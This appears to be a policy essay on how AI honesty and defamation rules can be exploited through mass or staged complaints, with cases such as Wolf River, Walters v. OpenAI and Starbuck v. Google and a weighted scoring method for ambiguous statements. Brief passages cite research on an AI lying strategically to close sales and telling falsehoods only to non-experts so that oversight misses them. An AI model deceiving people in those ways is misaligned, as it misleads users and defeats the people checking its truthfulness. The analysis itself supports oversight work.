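# Abuse of honesty and harm rules to attack or censor AI outputs, and how oversight can resist it

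## What AI honesty rules protect, and how complaints can exploit them

AI honesty rules are the laws, company policies and published standards that forbid AI systems from deceiving people or harming them with false statements. Andrew Bailey, then attorney general of Missouri, invoked one of these rules after ChatGPT, Meta AI and Gemini ranked Donald Trump last among the five most recent presidents on antisemitism. In his office's press release, *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*, Bailey called the answers factually inaccurate and treated them as possible consumer fraud.

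AI honesty rules protect people from real injuries. But people can also exploit them to get a true or lawful answer removed, or the AI's developer punished, because enforcement relies on complaints, which are usually easy to file. Whoever runs a complaints process has to help injured people without letting others misuse it. Bad faith is hard to prove, and some of the most bitterly contested complaints concern statements that were false.

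### Where the rules come from

In the United States, much of the protection against deception comes from consumer protection law, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces nationally. The FTC (1983) set out its test for deception in a policy statement to Congress. A representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer chooses or does about a product. The agency need not show that anyone was misled. States have similar laws. In December 2025, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild, attorneys general from 40 states warned leading developers that delusional outputs, and "sycophantic" outputs that pursue a user's approval, may break those laws. They added that some conversations, such as those encouraging a user to commit a crime, may also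 break criminal law.

Defamation law protects reputation, and damage to reputation is the easiest to count. The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025), a reprinted New York Times report, describes the case of Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota whose customers began cancelling contracts in late 2024. They had read in Google's AI-generated results that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state attorney general over deceptive sales practices, but no such lawsuit existed. Wolf River tried Google's correction tools without success, then sued, citing US$388,000 in terminated contracts.

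Courts have disagreed on how much a reader's scepticism helps the defendant. A judge in Georgia dismissed a suit by the radio host Mark Walters partly because the journalist who received ChatGPT's false embezzlement claim had not believed it. A Munich court rejected Google's argument that users knew not to trust AI blindly. It held Google directly liable for summaries that falsely tied two publishers to fraudulent schemes, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* reported in June (Connor, 2026). Google said it would appeal. The facts of the cases also differ, since Walters's case depended partly on one journalist who checked the claim, while the Munich summaries appeared before the general public.

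European data protection law also requires information about people to be accurate, whether or not an error harms anyone's reputation. ChatGPT produced a false story in which Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, had murdered two of his children and tried to murder the third. noyb's *Complaint* (2025), which the Vienna privacy group filed on Holmen's behalf, relies on the accuracy principle in Article 5(1)(d) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The group wants OpenAI to delete the output and adjust the model. noyb lists the case as pending, and the Irish regulator now leads it. Such complaints will probably take a long time to resolve. A Rome court annulled Italy's €15 million fine on OpenAI in March 2026, as Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) recounts, and no other European authority had published a final decision about ChatGPT's launch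 period.

Developers also set their own honesty rules. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the company's published rules for its Claude models, forbids even white lies because people need to be able to trust what AI systems tell them. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), models should refuse to answer questions about confidential instructions rather than lie. They may depart from the truth only as a last resort, to protect information that is explicitly marked confidential or that a user is clearly trying to extract in bad faith.

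App stores and other distributors add their own rules because they can spread falsehoods widely. Microsoft's MSN portal showed Irish readers an AI-written article about a broadcaster's trial for sexual misconduct beside a photograph of Dave Fanning, a radio host whom nobody had charged. Under Google Play's *AI-Generated Content* policy, apps that generate content with AI must let users report offensive output without leaving the app, and developers should use the reports to inform filtering. This gives users a quick way to get protection, but it also means that the number and content of complaints can influence what the app produces later.

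### Deception, lies, truthfulness and honesty

Deception means causing someone to hold a false belief. A speaker can do this by leaving something out, without saying anything false, so the FTC's test covers omissions. Anthropic's definition is narrower in one respect, because it requires an attempt to create false beliefs that the person has not consented to and would not consent to if they understood what was happening. Google's summary deceived Wolf River's customers in the ordinary sense, though nobody has shown that the system attempted to deceive them.

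A human lie is usually an intentional falsehood that the speaker does not believe. Intention and belief are hard to identify in a language model, so *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) defines an AI lie as a false statement that some process strategically selected and optimised for the speaker's benefit, with little or no pressure towards truth. Under this definition, a sales chatbot that learns which falsehoods close a sale and uses them would be lying, whether or not it believes them.

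Their definitions of truthfulness and honesty separate three things that everyday speech runs together:

- A system is truthful if, for every statement S, whenever it states S, S is true.
- A system is honest if, whenever it states S, it believes S.
- A system is undeluded if, whenever it believes S, S is true.

An honest system believes whatever it states, so it is also truthful if it is undeluded, meaning that everything it believes is true. An honest system with false beliefs can repeatedly state falsehoods without breaking a rule about honesty. These definitions describe ideal systems, and in practice Evans and colleagues call a system truthful if it rarely states falsehoods.

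Evans and colleagues prefer to regulate truthfulness rather than honesty, chiefly because outsiders can check it. To judge honesty, someone would have to know what the system believes, and a developer could prevent that by building a system nobody can interpret. Training that rewarded both honesty and a profitable falsehood might also lead the system to believe the falsehood. A truthfulness rule makes complaints much easier to judge. For example, court records can settle whether Minnesota's attorney general sued Wolf River, without anyone inspecting the model. Where the truth is uncertain, Evans and colleagues propose to penalise only negligent falsehoods, those that an AI system could feasibly have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false.

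Anthropic calls Claude "truthful" when it sincerely asserts only what it believes to be true, which Evans and colleagues call "honest", and a careless complaint can exploit this difference in vocabulary. A false answer does not by itself show a breach of Anthropic's rule, since Claude may have believed it. Anthropic's honesty rules also cover only sincere assertions, meaning genuine first-person claims that something is true. A persuasive essay written on request, or a part in a role-play, is a performative assertion, which both sides know does not directly express the speaker's own view.

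### Who might exploit the rules

People have different motives for misusing complaints. A competitor wants to win customers. Wolf River's chief executive said that rival firms repeated the false lawsuit claim to potential clients. That is an abuse of a false answer, but a rival could just as easily complain about a true answer that recommends Wolf River. A person with something to hide wants an accurate record removed. A contractor that really had settled with its attorney general could file a complaint worded exactly like Wolf River's, and a reviewer could tell the two apart only by checking the facts. Pranksters may just want to see a company apologise for a harmless answer.

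Political groups might want kinder answers about their own side, harsher ones about their opponents, or a model that avoids the subject altogether. A complaint may bring influence over a model as well as a correction. Robby Starbuck, an influencer known for campaigns against diversity programmes, sued Meta over text from its Llama model that placed him at the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021. Starbuck said he was at home in Tennessee. Meta settled and, as The Star reported, took him on as an adviser on policing its AI. He was disputing a specific factual claim, and the advisory role doesn't show why he sued.

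Officials can seek to change what a model tells everyone, and they hold legal powers that other complainants lack. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* observed that Bailey was in effect demanding more censorship from many of the companies that a congressional effort was already pursuing for disadvantaging right-wing views. The danger is not limited to one party or office. The FTC (2026) has proposed that when a developer deliberately shapes answers towards chosen ideological aims without disclosing it, this may count as deception. The digital rights group EFF (2026) objects that the agency would become a judge of accuracy. Evans and colleagues warned in 2021 that political interests could capture the bodies that judge AI truthfulness and use them for censorship or propaganda.

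All these aims are inferences from what a successful complaint would deliver. They say little about how often anyone acts on them.

### Three methods

A mass complaint is a set of many complaints about one output or system, prompted by a common organiser or call to action. It works best against a process that counts reports, because a hundred copies of one allegation can be mistaken for a hundred independent observations. If an app's filter tightened automatically with each report, the organiser would in effect control the filter. But organisation doesn't prove bad faith, and someone in Holmen's position may have no realistic way to pursue a large developer alone. Belgium's data protection authority once dismissed a complaint about a broadcaster's cookie banner because noyb, rather than the individual it represented, was driving the case. The European Data Protection Board overturned the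 dismissal, according to McCann FitzGerald's *EDPB Decision Opens Floodgates to Activist Driven Complaints* (2026).

Manufactured confusion is evidence of people being misled that somebody staged, provoked or selected to support a complaint. The complainant might build a false premise into the question, repeat it until a damaging answer appears, then crop the question out of the screenshot. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record an August revision of its behaviour rules that clarifies how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. When Starbuck later sued Google as well, a company spokesman said that a creative enough user can prompt a chatbot into saying something misleading. That is true, but it is also a convenient reply for a company whose system makes errors without provocation, as it did when Wolf River's customers simply looked the firm up.

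A literal reader judges a statement by its words alone and ignores the context that ordinary listeners would use. The FTC quotes an old ruling that the name "Danish pastry" is not deceptive just because a few people may believe all of it comes from Denmark. Bailey described the presidential ranking as an answer to a straightforward historical question, but ranking people from best to worst requires judgement. The FTC generally does not act against opinions when consumers understand their source and limits, but it does when people reasonably take them as implied statements of fact. A developer may also rely on a literal reading to defend an answer that misleads as a whole even though every sentence is true, which is why the FTC looks at the overall impression.

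### Why AI systems are exposed

Unlike a printed newspaper, a chatbot composes each answer afresh, usually with some randomness in the wording, so the same question may bring a different answer a minute later. A truthful complainant may therefore report something that no investigator can reproduce, and a developer may sincerely announce a fix that later fails. Google said it had acted quickly to fix the Wolf River error, but in November 2025 a search for Wolf River's name with the word "complaint" still produced a claim that the attorney general was suing the company.

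Anyone who wants to complain about a chatbot can also generate the evidence themselves, by prompting it many times and keeping the worst outputs, whereas someone who wants to sue a newspaper cannot make it print a libel. Honest investigators can just as easily rerun the question and vary its wording.

One change to a model or its filters can alter the answers that every user receives. Anthropic urges caution about Claude's own opinions for a similar reason, because a system that talks with many people at once can have an outsized effect on society. Some of the possible fixes are also crude. In an earlier noyb case about a wrong date of birth, OpenAI replied that it could not correct such data and could only block certain prompts, according to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*. Blocking prompts may remove true answers along with the false one.

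Deception can also be harder to detect at scale. Evans and colleagues point out that a conversational system could tell falsehoods to the people who know least about a subject and the truth to experts, so that the experts never notice. Reports from ordinary users may then be the only evidence of the problem, and a process that treats all such reports with suspicion would discard that evidence.

### Two kinds of error

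Oversight can fail through wrongful suppression, which removes or alters an output that broke no rule, or through missed deception, which leaves a rule-breaking output in place. A rule that ignores either error is easy to satisfy but useless. Evans and colleagues note that a system that makes no statements is trivially truthful and honest. They therefore ask developers to raise both the probability that what the system states is true and the probability that it will state a given truth when asked. Anthropic likewise tells Claude never to regard an unhelpful answer as automatically safe.

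People who judge complaints face the same problem. Suppose they receive 1,000 complaints, each about a different output, and 100 of those outputs broke a rule. Upholding every complaint would catch all 100 but wrongly suppress the other 900. If they rejected every complaint, they would suppress nothing and leave all 100 in place. They would still be right in 90 per cent of cases, so accuracy alone would make a worthless process look good.

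Missed deception often leaves an injured party with reason to complain, as Wolf River did. Wrongful suppression mostly hurts users who would have received a true answer and never learn that it was removed, so a process that relies only on complaints will tend to undercount it.

Anyone who sets up a complaints process first has to write the rule, then receive complaints, weigh how reliable the complainants are, and test whether the output misled anyone. They then have to choose a remedy, protect training data and safety filters, respond to officials, and handle appeals and abuse.

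## Writing the rule: whose reading of a statement counts

Anyone who writes a rule against false AI statements has to decide whose understanding of a statement counts. People rarely speak completely literally, and neither do AI systems trained on their writing. If the rule prohibits every sentence that is literally false, a complainant can use it against many harmless answers. But if it allows any statement that a developer can explain away by pointing to context, businesses like Wolf River will struggle to get real falsehoods corrected.

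### How a literal reading works

A literal reader ignores different context for different kinds of statements. In fiction and role-play, that context is the user's request. Someone who asks a chatbot to play a Victorian detective knows it wasn't really born in London in 1850 when it says so, but a screenshot of that reply alone appears to show an AI lying about being human. Satire depends on exaggeration and on where it appears, so anyone can pass off a mock news item as a false report by copying it without its headline.

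Metaphors and approximations depend on conventions that most speakers share. Evans and colleagues give the example "It will happen around 2pm", which can be more or less accurate but doesn't become false at any exact minute. A complainant could still report an error if the event happened at 2:09.

Quoting only part of a hedged opinion can misrepresent it. Evans and colleagues would treat a flat statement that a high minimum wage does not reduce employment as negligent, because the evidence doesn't justify that much confidence. They would allow an AI system to say that such laws do not seem to reduce employment much in most places, and that many people disagree. Leaving out the disagreement when quoting this answer turns it into something close to the flat statement. Evans and colleagues would even let a system say that the Earth seems flat to it, if it adds that almost every scientist disagrees,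 since unusual views sometimes expose a mistaken consensus.

If a system says "I think the sun is bright today", Evans and colleagues would normally judge this as a claim about the sun, unless the system had clearly ruled out that interpretation. If "I think" were enough to exempt a claim, a developer could escape the rule by adding it to every sentence.

Some literal readers are sincere. A person who is still learning English might take "a stone's throw" as a measurement, and plenty of people have believed satirical articles. Whether or not the complainant is sincere, the reviewer needs to see the whole conversation, including any instructions that set up a role, before judging one line of it. This requirement makes complaining harder for honest people, who may not have saved the conversation or may not want to hand over private messages. The reviewer can reduce that burden by letting complainants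 black out unrelated passages, or by getting the log from the developer with the complainant's consent.

### Sincere statements and performances

Anthropic's exemption for performative assertions deals with most complaints about fiction, role-play and essays written on request. The exemption depends on both sides knowing that the words are a performance.

A reviewer has to check whether the user shares that knowledge. A user who asked for a ghost story has it, but one who has spent months talking to a companion character may have lost it, and a child may never have had it. When a user stops role-playing and sincerely asks whether something is true, the reply should count as a sincere assertion even if the system answers in character.

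A performance can also reach people who don't know it is one. Suppose a user asks for a one-sided essay against a new bypass and posts it to the neighbours as an impartial summary. The neighbours have a real grievance, but it is against the user, and a model that refused to write one-sided essays would be less useful to debating students. If the essay also invents a criminal record for the bypass's contractor, calling it a performance does not undo the harm to the contractor. The exemption for performances should therefore cover only the honesty rule, leaving the rules on defamation and fraud in force.

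### Literal truth and the reasonable consumer

The simplest standard is literal truth, under which a reviewer compares the words with the facts. This leaves reviewers little room to favour their friends. But a reviewer would have to fault a travel assistant for calling a museum "a stone's throw" from the station, and would have to pass a sales chatbot that says no customer has ever sued the company, even if its contracts forbid customers to sue.

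American consumer law once strongly protected the most credulous readers. According to the course publisher Lumen Learning, before 1983 a statement needed only a "capacity to deceive" to count as deceptive. A federal appeals court said the public protected by the law included "the ignorant, the unthinking, and the credulous". That rule would have favored literal-minded complainants. The FTC's 1983 policy statement made their complaints harder to win because it adopted a test of whether a statement is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably. Critics said the test would also make deception harder to prove, which was a fair concern because swindlers tend to look for credulous people.

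A reading can be reasonable without being the most common one. According to a footnote in the 1983 statement, a material practice is deceptive if it misleads "a significant minority of reasonable consumers". The footnote does not put a number on "significant", so a complainant and a developer may argue about how many people read a statement a particular way.

In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, a response to the agency's proposal on undisclosed steering, Sayyed (2026) argues that when an implied claim is not clear on its face, the FTC needs outside evidence that reasonable consumers understand the words that way. His examples include surveys and consumer testimony. An organiser can supply testimony much more easily than a survey.

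Sayyed also points out that the 1983 statement allows puffery, the obvious exaggeration that ordinary customers do not take seriously. He counts the slogan "Like an expert in your pocket" as puffery, though a literal reader would take it to refer to a particular expert.

### The reasonable reader and Walters v. OpenAI

Courts in defamation cases ask how a reasonable reader would understand a statement, and the result can depend heavily on how much they assume that reader knows. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the reader knew a great deal. Riehl, a journalist who sat on the board of a gun-rights group called the Second Amendment Foundation, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the foundation. ChatGPT falsely said the suit accused Walters, who also worked with the foundation, of embezzling its money.

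Riehl had several reasons to doubt the accusation. The think tank AEI quotes the judge's finding that ChatGPT's responses included a warning that it could not access the internet or open the link he had supplied. Another response stated that it had no information about the period when the lawsuit began. Riehl had also seen OpenAI's general disclaimers and knew from experience that ChatGPT's answers were sometimes made up. He established within 90 minutes that the accusation was false, according to *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog.

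In May 2025 the Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. A reasonable reader "in Riehl's position", the judge wrote, could not have concluded that the answer stated actual facts about Walters. She added other grounds, any of which would have caused Walters serious trouble:

- He offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done to prevent the error. Releasing a system that sometimes makes mistakes was not negligent in itself, because that would make OpenAI liable however careful it had been.
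- As a public figure, he had to show that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. OpenAI's expert described its efforts to reduce errors as industry-leading, and Walters did not rebut this.
- He conceded that he had suffered no actual damage.

The case is therefore a weak guide to what would happen if an ordinary customer believed a false answer and acted on it. Goldman observes on his blog that lawsuits of this kind are pointless if general disclaimers are enough to defeat them. He also notes that OpenAI is so dominant that it more or less sets the industry standard a court would use to judge its care.

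A later ruling gave disclaimers less weight. In July 2026 the Delaware Superior Court, in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), refused to dismiss Starbuck's claim over 22 outputs from Google's AI tools, which included fabricated sexual assault accusations and a fabricated criminal conviction. Google did not argue that the statements were true. It relied on *Walters*, but the judge found that the comparison did not fit. Delaware law requires only that a third party would understand the statement as defamatory, so Starbuck did not have to show that anyone believed it. The judge also would not assume that Google's disclaimers had reached the people who asked about Starbuck, because nobody had yet produced evidence of what the disclaimers contained or who saw them.

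The two rulings are compatible. The Georgia judge had a full record of what one reader knew, whereas the Delaware judge had to accept Starbuck's allegations at that stage and made no finding that Google was liable. Those allegations included the chatbot's own supposed admission that it had given false information about Starbuck to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that Starbuck wanted the court to believe the chatbot on this point while calling it a fabricator on every other. The Delaware Superior Court replied that the admission was at least possibly true and that the parties could test it later. A complaints process with no later stage should give very little weight to what a chatbot reports about its own audience or motives, unless the developer's records support it.

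The Munich court that ruled against Google in May 2026 considered how a member of the public with no special knowledge would read the company's AI summary. The summary opened with a confident "Yes" before describing a publisher's supposedly dubious practices, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). The court found that the text made sense by itself and compared it to a newspaper teaser, for which a publisher is liable even if readers never open the article. Vetrugno (2026) notes in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that there was no visible warning that the summary might be unreliable.

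In the judgment LG München I (2026), the disputed search combined the company's name with the German word for a scam. Google did not dispute that its own autocomplete suggested this combination to anyone who typed the name. An innocent searcher could therefore easily have arrived at the same false answer, which bears on whether the publishers provoked it with what looks like a leading question.

Sometimes the choice of reader hardly matters. A cosmetic surgery clinic's chatbot told enquirers that its two managing directors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, titles that neither doctor held. It is hard to read "specialist in plastic surgery" on a clinic's website in a way that makes the answer true. *Liability for AI* (Eckert, 2026) describes how the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ordered the clinic to stop making the claim. The Hamm ruling was not final, and neither was the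 Munich one when The Decoder reported it in June.

### The negligent suspected-falsehood

Evans and colleagues judge the statement itself, not its effects. Requiring proof of damage would mean tracing events well beyond the conversation, which is slow and expensive. It would also miss people whom a falsehood harmed indirectly and people who never found out that it had deceived them. Judging the statement also helps a complaints process, because nobody gains by staging an injury and people with real complaints don't have to document one.

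The standard proposed by Evans and colleagues has two parts, and a statement breaks it only if it fails both. The first is ground truth, the evaluators' best judgement of whether the statement is unacceptably likely to be false. Evaluators can use everything known when they decide, including facts that emerged after the AI system answered. They also consider how confidently the system spoke, so a claim that is more than 50 per cent likely to be true might still fail if the system presented it as near certain. Because evaluators make mistakes, Evans and colleagues want them to hear evidence from the developer, publish reasons in at least some cases, and treat many of their judgements as provisional.

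The second part is negligence, meaning whether an AI system could feasibly have recognised the problem when it made the statement. The evaluators consider what information the system had or should have had, and what AI systems of the time could understand, but they don't count later discoveries against it. They also make no allowance for a particular system's weakness, since that would reward companies for deploying systems that seemed too weak to know better.

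Evans and colleagues suggest two ways to judge this. One is to put similar systems in the same situation and compare their answers. Their example is a sales system's claim that its hats block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only one type, UVB. If nearly all comparable systems would have given a more accurate answer or expressed uncertainty, the claim was negligent.

In the other method, evaluators give the statement an accuracy score between 0 and 1, and so does a group of benchmark AI systems trained to approximate the evaluators' scores. The statement is a negligent suspected-falsehood if both scores fall below a set threshold. If the evaluators score it at 0.2 but the benchmark systems give it 0.9, it does not count as one, because the evaluators know something that AI systems of the time could not reasonably have worked out. The threshold can rise as AI improves.

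ChatGPT's answer about Walters would fail the first part whatever Riehl believed, because the lawsuit did not accuse Walters of anything. Whether the answer was negligent is less clear. ChatGPT had no access to the document and had told Riehl so, which suggests that a better system would have declined to summarise it. But if rival chatbots would also have invented a summary, the answer would not count as negligent by comparison. Evans and colleagues recognise this difficulty and suggest that evaluators could build their own system for comparison, though this would be expensive to do for many subjects.

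### Giving each reading its weight

Before anyone can score a statement, they have to know what it means. Evans and colleagues point out that "Mount Everest is the biggest mountain in the world" is true if "biggest" means tallest and false if it means largest by volume. Their proposal is to score each reading separately, weight each score by how likely a listener is to take the statement that way, and add up the results:

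score = (w₁ × a₁) + (w₂ × a₂) + … + (wₙ × aₙ)

Here *a* is the accuracy of a reading, from 0 to 1, and *w* is the probability that a listener takes that reading. The values of *w* add up to 1.

If the travel assistant calls a museum "a stone's throw" from the station and the distance is 250 metres, the ordinary reading, that the museum is a short walk away, might score 0.95. The literal reading might score 0.05, since hardly anyone can throw a stone that far. If 3 per cent of listeners take the phrase literally, the weighted average is (0.97 × 0.95) + (0.03 × 0.05) = 0.923, which is above a pass mark of, say, 0.8.

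Suppose a rival museum recruits 200 people to write in and say that they expected to see the entrance from the platform. If the reviewer concludes from the letters that 40 per cent of listeners read the phrase literally, the score becomes (0.60 × 0.95) + (0.40 × 0.05) = 0.59, and the answer fails even though neither its wording nor the distance has changed. Each extra percentage point of literal readers lowers the score by 0.009, so the answer drops below the 0.8 threshold once the reviewer's estimate passes about 17 per cent.

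Evans and colleagues set out to judge statements without looking at their effects, but their method for ambiguous statements still depends on facts about listeners, which a campaign can distort. The benchmark systems don't protect against this if they score only the accuracy of each reading and the weights given to the readings come from elsewhere.

The letters show how people who complained understood the phrase, but almost nothing about how everyone else did, because visitors who found the walk to the museum short had no reason to write. The share of users who understand the phrase each way must therefore be measured in a sample chosen by someone independent of both the complainant and the developer. The developer has reasons to prefer a flattering sample, such as experienced users who know how the product usually behaves. Even 100 users picked at random would normally be enough to tell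 a share of 3 per cent from one of 40 per cent.

It also matters what listeners are asked. Evans and colleagues tentatively define a reading's weight as how likely listeners think the system would be to choose that reading if asked what it meant. This judgment is harder to fake than a report of one's own confusion. A letter-writer can easily claim to have taken "a stone's throw" literally, but would be less believable claiming that the travel assistant, if asked, would have said it meant a measurement.

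They also suggest separating the job of interpreting a statement from the job of deciding whether it is true. If different people do these jobs, a developer or complainant who disagrees with the result can see whether the reviewers misjudged the facts or only the share of readers who would take the statement each way.

Sampling listeners costs money and delays a decision, and someone harmed by the statement may lose customers in the meantime. Reviewers can skip it when every plausible reading gives the same result, as with a false report of a criminal conviction.

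### When the average hides a badly misled minority

A weighted average can give the same score to a statement that makes some listeners walk an extra minute and one that puts some in hospital. Suppose a health chatbot reassures users that a day without food never killed anyone. 97 per cent take this to mean that a healthy adult can safely skip a day's meals, a reading that scores 0.95. The other 3 per cent think it covers everybody, including people who inject insulin, and that reading scores 0.05. The total is 0.923, the same as for the museum. If a million people read the answer, 30,000 of them come away with a dangerous belief.

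Lowering the pass mark would make this worse, and raising it enough to fail the health answer would also fail the museum. A separate test that a good average cannot override would work better. The reviewer asks whether the developer could have foreseen that an identifiable group would read the statement in a harmful way, and whether acting on that reading could seriously hurt them. If both are true, the reviewer recalculates the score for that group alone. If half of insulin users thought the reassurance applied to them, their score would be 0.5.

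The FTC takes a similar approach to advertising. When a practice affects or mainly targets a particular group, the agency judges reasonableness from that group's perspective, as BBB National Programs' *Politics Aside, Advertising Gains Guidance on Deception and Substantiation in the 1980s* (2021) explains. A general-purpose chatbot has no particular target audience, so a rule for AI systems should explicitly mention foreseeable users, such as people with diabetes who ask a health chatbot about fasting.

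The separate test creates another opening for abuse, because a campaigner can claim to speak for vulnerable people and almost any answer might reach a child. Requiring serious harm rules out many of these complaints. Evidence should also come from members of the group, or from people who treat or care for them, since a random sample of all users may include very few of them. Even the museum answer could fail, since a visitor who has told the assistant they can walk only 50 metres would have a fair complaint about "a stone's throw".

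### True words that mislead, and warnings that don't warn

One objection is that a context-sensitive rule would always give developers an excuse. Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025) describes a brief in which Walters's lawyers made a similar argument, calling OpenAI "the high-tech equivalent of the neighborhood gossip," who admits to not knowing whether a story is true but tells it anyway.

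When a statement is literally true, the literal rule is the one that excuses it, which is the reverse of what the objection claims. In the earlier example of the company whose contracts forbid customers to sue, "No customer has ever sued us" scores a perfect 1 under a literal rule. Suppose 90 per cent of listeners conclude that customers have been satisfied, a reading that scores 0.1, and the rest take the statement literally. If the reviewer counts that conclusion as a reading of the statement, the total is (0.90 × 0.1) + (0.10 × 1) = 0.19.

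Evans and colleagues want AI systems to avoid misleading people with true statements, but they leave this out of their main standard because it is too vague to enforce consistently. They rely partly on follow-up questions. A user who suspects a trick can ask whether a trusted third party would judge the answer misleading, and the system must then admit that it is misleading, refuse to answer, or tell a much plainer falsehood. This works only for people who are suspicious enough to ask, and Wolf River's customers apparently were not. A complaints process should therefore also consider the overall impression an answer gives, as the FTC does.

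The objection is stronger for disclaimers. A developer can attach "AI can make mistakes" to everything it produces, and a reviewer who accepts this as context will never uphold a complaint. Sayyed, who criticises much of the FTC's recent proposal, agrees with it that a disclaimer buried in terms of service is inadequate and that a disclosure has to be prominent enough to correct readers' expectations. Google's argument in Munich was also awkward for Google. The Decoder reports the court's remark that the summaries would lose much of their benefit if everyone recognised them as unreliable.

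The most useful warning in *Walters* was ChatGPT telling Riehl that it could not open the document he wanted it to summarise, which gave him a reason to distrust that particular summary. A reader cannot tell from a general notice at the bottom of the screen which sentence to doubt. The rule should count a warning as context only if it concerned the disputed claim and the people who received the statement saw it. The developer should have to prove both, since it controls the screen and usually keeps the logs.

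## Receiving complaints when many arrive at once

The number of complaints about an answer depends on how many people saw it, how many of them objected to it, how many of those complained, and how often each of them did. An organiser can get more people to complain, and to complain more often, without the answer misleading anyone else, so hundreds of complaints do not show that the answer misled hundreds of people. The count can also be far below the number of people misled, since people who still believe a falsehood have no reason to complain about it.

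A mass complaint may come from many real people who each send the same prepared letter, or from one person with many accounts. Software can reword the letter so that no two copies match, and an organiser can sign it with the names of people who have never seen it.

### When a few people file most complaints

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting, received a few hundred indecency complaints in 2001 and 2002, then 240,000 in 2003. An activist group, the Parents Television Council, filed 99.8 per cent of the 2003 complaints, according to an FCC estimate that the trade magazine Mediaweek obtained and ArtsJournal's *99 Percent Of FCC Complaints Made By One Group* summarised. TV Technology's *Indecency Complaints Rise Again* gives different FCC totals, 14,000 for 2002 and 166,683 for 2003. Both sets of figures show a large jump, which coincided with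 a boom in online filing.

The pattern was even clearer in July 2005. Next TV's *PTC Drives Spike In Smut Gripes* reported that the FCC logged 23,547 complaints that month and that the council, on its website, said it had contributed 23,542. If both counts are right, only five came from other sources. In August, the total fell to 1,716.

None of this shows that the complaints were insincere, and the FCC still had to look at the programmes. The FCC denied 21 of the group's complaints in *Complaints by Parents Television Council Against Various Broadcast Licensees* (2005). Next TV's *FCC Denies Three-Dozen Smut Complaints* counted 36 rejections in all, covering episodes of *The Simpsons*, *Friends* and other popular series.

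A few households can make most of an airport's noise complaints, because each can complain repeatedly. Dourado and Russell (2016), in *Airport Noise NIMBYism*, found that a single house in Washington accounted for 6,852 of the 8,760 complaints to Reagan National Airport in 2015, almost 19 a day. In Denver, one person living 30 miles from the airport made 3,555 of the year's 4,870 complaints, and only 42 households complained. The Washington complainant, an Italian astronaut, disputes the number, according to Plane & Pilot's *Astronaut Files Thousands Of Airport Noise Complaints*.

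Dourado and Russell worked at the Mercatus Center, a think tank that favours market solutions, and they worry that a handful of callers has made noise rules too strict. Their figures show that complaints exaggerate how many people are upset, but not that the callers imagined the noise, since 19 calls a day may describe 19 aircraft. MPR News' *Researchers* (2016), which counted 6,196 complaints from 308 people in Minneapolis in one month, argued for seeking common ground with frequent complainers instead of calling them crazy.

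A complaints desk for AI systems should therefore count the people who complain separately from the outputs they complain about. If one person reports the same answer twenty times, reviewers have one thing to check, not the twenty they would have if each report were about a different false answer.

### Submissions written with AI

Chatbots have made complaints much easier to write, but reading and answering them still takes time. Kommersant's *The Guardian* (2026), a Russian summary of a Guardian report from November, describes British public bodies struggling with very large numbers of AI-written complaints and enquiries. A senior caseworker for the Labour Party estimated that AI had helped write half of the emails her team receives. Researchers in Berlin and at GovAI and the Cooperative AI Foundation have named the practice "agentic flooding".

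A complaint may be right even if a chatbot drafted it. Chatbots also help people who cannot write a formal letter or pay someone to do it, a benefit described by the title of TechRadar's report on the same trend, *'Everyone's got a free lawyer'*. AI may also be only one cause of a surge. *Property complaints surge 50% as AI reshapes disputes* (Loc, 2026) reports that complaints to Britain's Property Ombudsman rose by more than half between the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2026. Housing reform, greater awareness of consumer rights and AI all contributed.

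The largest flood of complaints is probably at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the American agency that takes complaints about banks, lenders and credit bureaus. It received 6.6 million in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2024, and 88 per cent were about credit reports, according to Orrick's *CFPB reports complaint volume doubled in 2025* (2026). The CFPB blames overlapping causes, including AI tools, social media influencers who urge followers to complain, and businesses that try to raise credit scores by disputing accurate information.

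Credit repair firms want much the same thing as someone who complains about a true AI answer, which is to remove accurate but unflattering information. One expert quoted in National Mortgage News' *Experts weigh whether CFPB database tweaks help or hurt* said that these firms often use automated systems to challenge every negative item on a credit report. The volume of challenges overwhelms investigations until accurate entries are removed.

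Yet the three national credit bureaus closed 2.1 million complaints in 2025 with some form of non-monetary relief, such as a correction, up from 1.3 million in 2024. That figure is not a count of real errors, because companies used the closing categories inconsistently, as the CFPB found, and a bureau may sometimes delete an accurate entry because checking it would cost more. But even if only a quarter of those complaints were justified, an agency that had discarded them all because of their volume would have ignored more than half a million justified complaints.

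Southern California's regional air quality agency received more than 20,000 comments against a plan to put fees on gas heaters, according to Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprinted Los Angeles Times report. The comments came through CiviClick, a company that advertises AI help with writing advocacy letters, though nobody has established how the campaign used AI. When agency staff contacted a small sample of the supposed authors, five replied. Two confirmed that they had sent a message, and three knew nothing about it.

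Five replies are too few to estimate how many of the 20,000 comments were false, and the agency drew no conclusion. The comments may not have defeated the plan on their own. Before the board rejected it by 7 votes to 5, a federal prosecutor had threatened a legal challenge, and about 250 people joined the meeting, many of them worried about costs. Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules* reports that environmental and health campaigners have since asked officials to investigate.

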